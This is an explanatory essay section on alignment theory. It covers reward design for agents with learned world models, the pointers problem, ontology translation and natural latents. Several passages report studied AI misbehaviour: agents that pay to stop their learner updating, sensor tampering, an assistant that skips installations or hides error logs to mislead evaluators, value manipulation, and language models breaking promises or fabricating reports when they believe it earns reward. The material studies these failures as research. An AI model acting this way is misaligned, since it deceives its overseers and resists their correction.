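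Suppose the tank agent will read its sensor tomorrow and then decide whether to fill the tank. Under its current model, the sensor is right 90% of the time, so the agent expects a score of 0.85. But its learner will refit the model tonight, and the agent assigns a 10% chance to an unlucky batch of data producing a model in which the sensor is reversed. With that model, the agent would fill the tank after a "full" reading and leave it alone after an "empty" one. Under the current model, that behaviour has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

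An agent that foresees this expects 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.81, so it would give up as much as 0.04 in expected utility to switch the learner off. This is sensible if the sensor works. But if the sensor is reversed, relearning would raise the true expected utility from 0.45 to 0.85, and the agent would be giving up utility to keep a wrong model.

Everitt and colleagues state the general result in their Claim 8. An agent with belief-based rewards that foresees changes to its model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model, meaning a reason to preserve it as a means to reward. It could also accept the new model if someone updated the reward function to match. For example, the agent with the boxes would have no reason to resist the new order of the numbers if its reward function then read the second number instead of the first.

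Claim 9 covers an agent that ignores future changes. The tank agent would then expect 0.85 with the learner on or off, so it would pay nothing to switch it off. In general, such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can want to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of causes leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. For the agent that ignores changes, no such chain passes through a future model, because the present model supplies every belief that counts. (Where a chain does exist, the agent might still have nothing to gain, which is why Claim 8 contains the word "may".)

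An agent of this kind won't feed its learner false records or resist when engineers retrain it, but it also won't use any resources to stop a stranger from corrupting the records. Everitt and colleagues discuss the same trade-off for reward functions, where the better design depends on whether it matters more to prevent accidents or to let people make changes.

The training method may determine, without anyone intending it, whether an agent takes such changes into account. Some work suggests that agents trained by Q-learning, which values an action on the assumption that the best choices will follow, may naturally ignore them. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the choices the agent actually makes next, may naturally take them into account.

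Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption could fail in an ordinary workplace, for example if an operator checks the agent's estimate every evening and fills the tank if the estimate is low. The agent can then get a full tank without filling it itself by making its future model pessimistic, and its present model correctly predicts that this will work. Claim 9 also requires the agent to plan as if its later selves won't use their updated models as information about the world.

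### Learning the value of one's own updates

Hibbard proposes a different solution to the conflict between an agent's updates and its present utility function. In an email to other researchers, Hibbard (2015) explained that the agent can learn a function that assigns a value to each proposed action, given its history so far. Every part of the agent's definition can contribute to this function, including how its model and utility function will change. Benja Fallenstein, his correspondent, gave the example of an agent whose score has risen each time it upgraded its hardware. Even a crude model can predict from this record that another upgrade will help, without simulating what the agent would do with it.

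In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent calculates the discounted total of the utility that followed each past action, using the environment model it had just before that action. It then learns the most probable program for this record of actions and values, and uses the program to choose its next action. Hibbard argues that the program will capture the whole procedure by which the agent's utility function develops, so the agent's updates will no longer conflict with its choices.

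His equations seem to leave part of the conflict in place. They value an action using the model from just before it, so an agent gets no credit for corrupting its own learner. But suppose the record includes a time when something switched the learner off. The old model will tend to rate choices made with it higher than choices made with a new model. The agent could then learn from the record that switching the learner off leads to higher value, and switch it off itself.

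Hibbard limits this risk by excluding actions that directly modify the agent's program from its options. He accepts that a simple filter can't catch every indirect route, such as building another agent to make the change. He also doesn't prove that the agent will keep to its designers' intentions, and claims only to make a departure less likely.

The agent also has trouble judging events that have never happened to it, because it looks no further ahead than its next action and learns values from experience. Hibbard proposes a training stage in which people force upgrades and damage on the agent so that it can learn the value of each.

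### Reading the belief state

An agent that leaves its model alone may still fake its observations. According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards prevent this only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has done its task. Otherwise the agent can look for belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. They point out that if the agent doesn't tamper with its model, the relationship between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so interpreting those beliefs is at least possible in principle.

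In practice, the belief state might be thousands of numbers inside a neural network. Developers would probably have to train the reward function to read them. It would then resemble the frozen reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, which gave inflated scores to unfamiliar responses. Each time developers retrained the network, they might also have to retrain the reward function, because what the numbers represent could have changed.

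The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. A model trained to predict observations needs to represent a hidden state only if that state could affect something the agent might observe. If nobody will ever open the tank and the water affects no instrument, a perfect predictor can leave the water out. In the grid world where an agent can paste four fake diamonds over its view, trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent might then see the real diamonds again, so a good predictor has to keep track of them. If the fakes were permanent, the predictor would not have to represent where the real diamonds were.

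Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it has clearly completed its task, which would give it a reason to produce clear evidence. This is useful when the agent can get evidence only by doing the task. But it also makes the reward depend on the agent's confidence passing a threshold. When the tank agent earned a reward for being 80% confident, it did best by choosing a blurred sensor and leaving the tank alone.

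### Exploiting a model and changing it

An agent can exploit existing errors in its learned model, or it can change the model by changing the data the model learns from. Scoring every plan with the current model removes the incentive to change the model, but not the incentive to exploit its errors.

Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated the first problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With little randomness in the model, it survived for about 2,090 steps there but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model more random, which made such tricks less reliable. At the best setting, the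 agent averaged about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the game.

The same learned model generated both the fireballs and the score, so this agent had no separate scoring model to exploit. Hibbard's agent would be just as vulnerable because it also plans and scores with one model.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the second problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a recommender's suggestions change what its users want to see. The researchers built small tests in which a learner could increase its later rewards by changing its later circumstances, although its designers wanted it to pursue only immediate reward.

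They found that an outer training loop could bring out this behaviour. The loop compared a population of learners over time and copied the more successful ones, which favoured learners that changed their circumstances to their own advantage. Moving the learners between environments reduced the problem, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

This matters for Claim 9, which concerns what an agent has reason to do given its own objective. If developers run many agents and keep those with the best results months later, they may select agents that influence their own training data, even if no agent's objective rewards this.

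### Separating the learner from the agent

Developers could also train the model before they let any agent act on it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a first-stage system that learns a model of the world but takes no actions. It still needs to see how actions affect the world, so a large number of surrogate agents act in its place, each communicating with only one person. Hibbard argues that the first-stage system can't gain by reporting a false model, because it judges models only by how well they explain the history, which is complete before it computes the model. A second agent then acts on the reported model, and its designers can delay this agent until they judge the model accurate enough.

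More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similarly structured system, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions using those theories. Because it would keep track of its uncertainty instead of settling on one theory, it would give the tank from the earlier example a 0.58 chance of being full, whereas relying on the single best theory would give 0.9. The paper suggests using the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

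A predictor without goals can still affect the world through its answers. If people act on a forecast of a bank run, they may cause the run. Hibbard's argument covers a system that fits a model to a finished history, but not developers who keep whichever predictors later prove most accurate. Those developers may select predictors whose forecasts help bring about the events they predict.

The learner also depends on data others collect. If no surrogate ever tapes over a sensor, the model may not include tape, and the agent that acts on the model may be the first to discover it. Developers could add the agent's experience to the training data, as Hibbard's second agent does when it relearns its model. But the agent's actions would then shape the model again, and the designers would rely on the agent to ignore that influence when it plans. If they stop training instead, the scoring model is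 frozen. It is still richer than anyone could write by hand, but it can't be updated with what the agent discovers.

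## Why do human values make the choice of model harder?

People formed their values using their own models of the world, which differ from both the model an engineer writes and the model an agent learns. For a tank of water this hardly matters, since every reasonable model includes water. But people also care about justice, friendship and the happiness of strangers, and they think about these things using models that nobody has written down and that may be wrong. John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes it hard even to say what an AI should learn when it learns human values.

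### A person as a Bayesian agent

Wentworth makes his case with an idealised person, which shows that the difficulty doesn't come from human irrationality. This person updates by Bayes' rule and has a causal model, a network of variables $X$ in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The person chooses the actions $A$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X)\mid do(A)\right]$$

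where $do(A)$ means that the person brings $A$ about, and the expectation comes from the person's own model.

Most of the variables in $X$ are latent. A person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light and vibrations that reach their eyes and ears. Utility depends mainly on how these inferred things really are, whatever the person believes about them. Wentworth imagines paying to have your name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never find out, but you still would not have got what you wanted.

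The person also leaves most of the model unevaluated. A computer program can represent an infinite list by storing a rule that generates the items and computing only the ones it needs, and Wentworth thinks people's models of the world work in a similar way. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

$$u(X)=\sum_i f_i(X_i)$$

If a decision affects only $X_3$, the person can compare the options by comparing $f_3(X_3)$ and ignore everything else. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it, because none of their choices has a predictable effect on the stranger. But then an observer can't infer from their choices how much they value it. Even a complete record of an ideal agent's behaviour leaves part of its utility function undetermined.

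An AI meant to help this person has to maximise a function of variables that the person may never estimate and may not have enough evidence to settle. Some of these variables may not match anything in the AI's model or in the world. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as saying which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. He chose the name because these variables feel from the inside like pointers to real things.

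Some of the pointers, such as the one to trees, clearly work, while others have no target. You can learn something about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could discover that pattern and use it to make predictions. Wentworth tries to make this idea precise in his later work on natural latents.

### Ghosts and hidden graves

Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. They want more than to believe that the ghosts are happy, so an AI can't fulfill their wish by faking messages from happy ghosts. But if there are no ghosts, an accurate model has no variable for their happiness, and it's unclear what an AI with that model should do.

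In Wentworth's other main example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as a similar one without a genocide. When the pictures of a world include mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

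Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would work for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and an accurate model that includes those actions. Real people can't trace all the effects of an action, and their models may be too inaccurate to predict those effects. Some actions may not fit into their models at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which a premodern thinker might have had no way to represent.

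The person's ranking doesn't reflect whether the genocide is happening, which is a matter of fact. In the case of the ghosts, there may be no fact for the person to be wrong about. Wentworth points out that calling the genocide case a mistaken estimate already assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because it assumes that the person's utility has a true value that the estimate can differ from.

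If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be bad, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person's utility depends on may be undefined. For example, suppose a medieval patient wants a doctor to restore the balance of his humours. An AI that adopts his model might bleed him. An AI that uses modern medicine could probably do much more for him, but its model has no variable for the balance of humours.

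Steinhardt's warning about misspecified models concerned variables in the AI's model, which engineers can at least try to improve. Wentworth considers the problem he raises more severe because AI designers can't choose the model in a person's head.

### The person's own model as a scorer

The person's model, $H$, is a third candidate for the scoring model. The score of a history $h$ would be $u_H(h)$, with $H$'s latent variables $x$ in place of the hidden states. The utility function $U$ is certain to be defined, because it refers to $H$'s own variables. (Using the person's prior along with their utility function is a serious proposal with defenders.) But nobody can read $H$ out of a person's head, and the person sees only part of the agent's history, $o(h)$, from which they form beliefs $P_H(x\mid o(h))$.

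Developers can learn something about those beliefs by asking people how well things are going. But if they use the answers as the agent's score, the agent has a fixed scorer that sees less than it does. Whenever the agent knows something about the evidence that the scorer doesn't, it can raise its score by changing what the scorer sees, like the agent that taped over its sensor.

The argument from total expectation would rule this out only if the person and the agent assigned the same probabilities to the agent's behaviour.

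### When evaluators see only part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* works out what this incentive does to systems that developers train on human feedback. Let $G(s)$ be the true return of a sequence of states $s$, meaning the discounted sum of its rewards, and let $B(s\mid o)$ be the beliefs of an evaluator who sees only $o=O(s)$. The evaluator values these observations at

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

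When the evaluator compares two sequences of observations, the probability of choosing the first rises with the difference between these values. Ordinary training treats the evaluator as if they had seen everything, so it learns the return $G_{\text{obs}}(s)=(BG)(O(s))$. It then optimizes the policy to maximize the average of this return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$.

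The evaluator can err in two directions:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

The first is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return and the second the amount by which they underestimate it. Averaged over the sequences that a policy produces, they give

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+\bar E^+-\bar E^-$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ but also a lower $J$, which means that it gives up too much to make the evaluator better informed. The paper compares this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

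The main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. The first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so by the identity above its $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ must be higher. This requires a higher $\bar E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $\bar E^-$, which is overjustification.

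In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The normal log records only errors, so it is empty whether the installation succeeds or the assistant skips it. A detailed log would confirm success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time, that success is worth 5, that failing and skipping are worth 0, and that a detailed log after a success subtracts 1. A trusting evaluator who sees an empty log gives success a probability of 0.9, and a suspicious one gives it 0.1.

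| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator takes a silent log as a sign of success, so the assistant learns to skip the installation. The suspicious evaluator teaches it to produce logs that nobody wants to read. No level of trust in between makes the normal log look best, because skipping always produces a silent log and a normal installation produces one only half the time.

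The paper's experiments show the same switch from detailed logs to skipping as trust rises, and it happens where the theory predicts in all but four cases. In the example where the assistant hides error messages, the switch point matches the theory exactly. The theorem also extends to methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. These results don't require the system to intend to deceive anyone, because the definitions refer only to returns and errors.

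### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If developers knew $B$, they could account for it when interpreting the feedback. The paper proves that the evaluator's choices then determine $G$ up to a constant and a set of changes called the *ambiguity*. A change to $G$ belongs to this set if it could result from changing the rewards for individual states and leaves $(BG)(o)$ the same for every possible observation $o$. If the only such change is zero, enough feedback determines the best policy.

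In the example of the hidden error messages, the ambiguity is nonzero. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks it 80% likely that the assistant left error messages on and 20% likely that it suppressed them. If these outcomes are worth 5 and 2, respectively, the log is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 to the evaluator. It would also be worth 4.4 if the outcomes were worth 3 and 10. A system that learns the second pair will suppress errors despite having a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, and more feedback of the same kind can't correct it.

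The paper tests the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary training doesn't find the best policy in any of them. Training that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account finds it in three, including those with the trusting and the suspicious evaluator of the logs. In the fourth, the trained policy still hides errors because of the ambiguity. One of the three successful settings also has ambiguity, and the paper attributes that success to luck. These are tiny problems in which the developers know $B$ exactly, but a further theorem shows that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in $B$ cause only small errors in $G$.

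A bigger obstacle is that nobody has beliefs about the complete state of a complicated environment. The paper suggests modelling evaluators' expectations about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes up this idea. Its evaluators have their own ontology and form beliefs about that ontology's features from what they observe. The 2025 paper also considers when one model of an evaluator's beliefs "covers" another, and relates this to translations between ontologies.

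The pointers problem returns here because *When Your AIs Deceive You* defines $G$ over real states, which assumes that the evaluator's values apply to those states. That assumption is reasonable for software installation, but a person who wants ghosts to be happy may have no such $G$, in which case $E^+$ and $E^-$ are undefined too.

Developers could also try to give evaluators a better view. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) assumes the same incentive but allows the observation to be any partial view of the whole episode, including the agent's actions, since people may lack the time or capacity to assess everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions combining partial observations that are easy to obtain with a few full ones that are harder to obtain. It also suggests letting evaluators question the system about what they can't see. To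 get useful answers, someone would have to translate from the system's ontology into a human one.

### Several problems under one name

Wentworth took the name "pointers problem" from Abram Demski. Demski found that readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about which difficulty was the main one, and his *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates these difficulties. Goodhart's law is part of the background. Here it means that a system that optimises an approximation of human values will usually end up far from the actual values.

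People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI to simply maximise their verdicts. Even with a perfect model of human judgement, the AI would favour worlds that look good to people over worlds that are good. Demski calls this the problem of *amplified values*, because solving it would require specifying what people would conclude if they could judge better. One proposal is to use the outcome of an idealised debate, in which AIs argue and people judge.

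Developers also can't write out human values in full, so they have to supply something much smaller, such as a training objective, that directs a system to learn them. This is called the *compressed pointer* problem.

Another difficulty is *identifiability*. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal values, even if we prefer simple explanations. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Decision theorists have proved that an agent's choices can determine its utility function uniquely, but the proofs usually assume far more choices than anyone will ever face. Leonard Savage's version requires preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including nonsensical ones.

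Wentworth's post is mainly about *ontology mismatch* and partly about amplification. The mismatch would remain even if an AI had an exact description of a person's values and beliefs, because the description would use terms that the AI's own model doesn't use.

Demski illustrates this with depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition, and an AI's more detailed model had no variable for that condition. The AI shouldn't convince people that it has cured depression, but it would give worse help if it used the human model instead of its own.

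Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. He expects a general method to be possible, as long as it can report failure when nothing corresponds. Demski is less sure that translation is the right goal and asks what the person being helped would want. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed someone is over your own, even if you couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory. Demski therefore suggests that an AI should use models that, by people's own standards, track the things they care about.

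Demski means by this that people believe the AI's estimates match the truth. If the aim were for the AI's estimates to match people's own, the AI could achieve it by fooling them. The suggestion handles depression well, but it relies on people to judge which models deserve trust, and a persuasive system might influence that judgement. Demski's partial answer is that people can also examine how the AI is designed.

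He also finds the ghost example too easy. If there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, and a Bayesian who has allowed for that possibility already has values that cover it. To make the example harder, he supposes that a person's reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all come down to keeping ancestral ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep all those values, drop them all, or keep only the ones they would have had anyway. They don't trust their first reaction to be right, so they need philosophical help, and an AI can't work out what to do just by predicting that reaction perfectly.

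*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a milder version, in which someone asks you questions based on an inaccurate ontology. You can keep translating your answers into their terms, or try to redirect the questions towards things that exist, which probably won't work until you have explained a lot of background.

Dewey's observation-utility maximisers avoid what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, where an agent seizes control of its own reward. The hard problem, manipulation, remains: an AI that serves human values changes those values to make them easier to satisfy. The AI could serve the values people hold at each moment, so that it gains nothing by changing what they will want later. This resembles current-model scoring, and it makes the AI's goals as changeable as the people it serves. Alternatively, the AI could serve the values people held when they switched it on. Like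 frozen scoring, this keeps the goal stable, but the AI may then resist people who have since changed their minds.

Another option, which Demski thinks came from Armstrong, is for the AI to plan as though it couldn't manipulate people's values. Demski objects that the AI's predictions could become absurd. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same message and are equally easy to persuade. An AI that has to treat only Sally's values as fixed will plan as though the message could change Ben's values but not Sally's.

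### Would a capable system simply know what people mean?

A commenter named Richard raises the main objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post. He expects an advanced AI to understand very well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of the speaker would want those words to refer to. If so, people can pick out the right variable in the AI's model by describing it in English.

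Wentworth replies that the AI also has to *do* what people mean, so its programming or training must aim at that meaning. He imagines an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he intends and still give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice before he presses the button.

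Richard agrees but sees this as a different problem, which he calls the motivation problem, of how to make an agent care about a given function of the variables in its model. An alien might come to agree with you on what human happiness is and still not care about it. With a child who believes in ghosts, the problem is instead that the concept refers to nothing. Wentworth answers that even if the right variable exists somewhere in an AI, people have to be able to identify it, or refer to it precisely enough to build a training signal. He counts this as part of the pointers problem, but not the task of getting an AI to follow a specification once people have one.

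So far they disagree mostly about where one problem ends and the other begins. Another commenter, Adam, raises a more substantial doubt about whether understanding words guarantees shared concepts. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient way to achieve fusion, while a person's concept includes safety precautions. Another participant distinguishes an AI that can predict how people will react to words from one whose concepts refer to the same things as theirs. Training on human language clearly rewards the first ability. It probably also produces much of the second in familiar situations, but an AI could still have the first without the second in situations that people have never discussed.

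Recent evidence on language models bears on the motivation half of the dispute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of a model's reinforcement learning. The researchers made some copies of the model believe that the organisation's leadership demanded honesty while the grader rewarded completing the task, and made other copies believe the reverse. Early-stage copies broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when they believed it rewarded honesty. The gap was much wider for late-stage copies, whose rate fell to 9% when they believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, of how often the copies fabricated reports, showed the same pattern.

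The late-stage copies had information about what their leadership wanted, but their actions depended heavily on what they thought would earn reward. This supports the point on which Wentworth and Richard agree, that knowing what people want doesn't ensure acting on it. The evidence is limited to two tests with artificially induced beliefs. It also has little bearing on Adam's doubt, because almost anyone would call breaking an explicit promise dishonest. A test of that doubt would need cases that people and the model might classify differently because their concepts differ, and where people could still tell which classification they would endorse.

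## Can a utility stated in one model be carried over to another?

A person's utility function can guide an AI that uses a different model if someone can translate between the two. Let $x$ stand for the person's latent variables and $z$ for the hidden states in the AI's model $M$. A translation $\phi(x\mid z)$ gives the probability of each $x$ when the AI's model is in state $z$, and the score of a history becomes

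$$u(h)=\sum_z P_M(z\mid h)\sum_x \phi(x\mid z)\,U(x)$$

The AI then uses its own model for inference, while the person's variables still determine what is valuable. Two models that predict observations equally well can have completely different hidden states, so finding $\phi$ is not always trivial.

### Models that make the same predictions

Suppose the water level $z_1$ and temperature $z_2$ of a tank vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in suitable units. A second model describes the same tank with the variables

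$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These are also independent and have the same normal distribution. Since $w_1$ and $w_2$ determine the level and the temperature, the second model can match every prediction of the first, including those about the effects of each action.

Suppose people tell the agent to make the first variable as high as possible, by which they mean the water level. The agent can either raise the level by 1 or raise the temperature by 2. In the original model, raising the level increases the first variable by 1, and raising the temperature doesn't change it. In the second model, the increases are 0.71 and 1.41, so an agent that uses this model heats the water. More data can't reveal the mistake, because both models fit any data equally well.

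This example is easy to construct because rotating a pair of independent standard normal variables doesn't change their distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is much more general. Take any model with at least two independent latent variables, so that their joint density is $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

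$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0 \quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every new variable therefore depends on every old one, but a model built on the new variables gives each observation the same probability as the old model does. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to give each underlying factor, such as an object's position, its own variable. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

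Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Statisticians have long known how to recover independent latent variables that combine linearly to produce the observations, as long as the variables are not normally distributed. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a similar result for many nonlinear models in which an additional observed variable, such as the time or a class label, changes the distributions of the latent variables enough. In the same year, Locatello and other collaborators showed that pairs of observations can be enough if only some factors change within each pair and the learner knows how many. For the tank, a learner could compare readings before and after someone adds water at the same temperature. Only the level changes, but in the rotated model both variables change. If the learner knows that exactly one factor changed, it can reject the rotated model.

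Results like these recover the variables but leave their order and scale undetermined, so someone still has to identify which one is the water level. They also assume that the factors people care about are among those that generate the data.

The rotated model still encodes the water level, though, as $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$. Anyone who knew this formula could carry the utility function over exactly.

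### An agent that replaces its own model

De Blanc (2011) proposed a way to calculate such a translation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its goal may no longer be defined. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

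De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each action $a$ has a matrix $T^a$ of probabilities for moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. He looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse.

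With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses the maps that minimise

$$\sum_a D(T_1^a\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^a\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_a D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

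where $D$ adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. (His printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his description in words.)

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

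| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map gives a utility of 1 to the fourth cell of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the third. This is right if the designers wanted the cell one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted the cell two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so we can't tell from the old model or its utility function which one the designers meant.

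Two maps between the models can also fit equally well, as a reversed variable fitted Hibbard's three-bit environment. If both models contain a sealed tank that no action changes and no sensor measures, a map that swaps "full" and "empty" fits as well as one that doesn't.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the models use continuous quantities or time steps of different lengths. He also questions whether to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state within a model. Designers might instead write a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

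In practice, he expects that before switching the agent on, programmers would specify the utility function in one model and translate it automatically into every model the agent might adopt. The agent could then not influence the translation, but the programmers would need to know in advance what kinds of models it might adopt.

### Latents that every good explanation contains

De Blanc's procedure returns a map even when nothing in the new model corresponds well to the old one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is certain to exist. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a latent variable $\Lambda$ that is a function of Bob's latents, whatever those are.

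The answer is a *natural latent*, which satisfies two conditions. Under *mediation*, the observables are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)$$

Under *redundancy*, each observable is enough to determine $\Lambda$ on its own:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

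A forum post also called *Natural Latents* illustrates both conditions with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy with the purple lines erased, and he adds purple lines of his own. Either finished picture reveals the green lines, so the green lines satisfy redundancy. Anyone who already knows the green lines learns nothing about one picture from the other, so they also satisfy mediation.

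Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latents satisfy mediation too, meaning they fully explain why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. They prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, both observables carry the same information about it. Bob's latents account for everything the observables share, so they contain this information. They may contain more, such as the exact number of litres in a tank where Alice distinguishes only "full" and "empty".

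For the converse, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's only if $X_1$ alone determines hers. The same argument applies to $X_2$, and the two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Real variables rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the error in Bob's mediation condition, measured as a KL divergence, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observable leaves. Then

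$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Suppose a tank is equally likely to be full or empty and doesn't change all day. Each sensor reading is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Let $X_1$ be the morning's readings and $X_2$ the evening's. The tank's state satisfies mediation exactly, and suppose Bob's latents do too. With one reading in the morning and one in the evening, each reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tank's state, so the bound is 0.94 bits. That guarantees almost nothing, since the state has only one bit of uncertainty before any readings. With ten readings each time, the remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.003 bits and the bound to about 0.005. Bob's latents must then determine the tank's state almost exactly, whatever variables his model uses.

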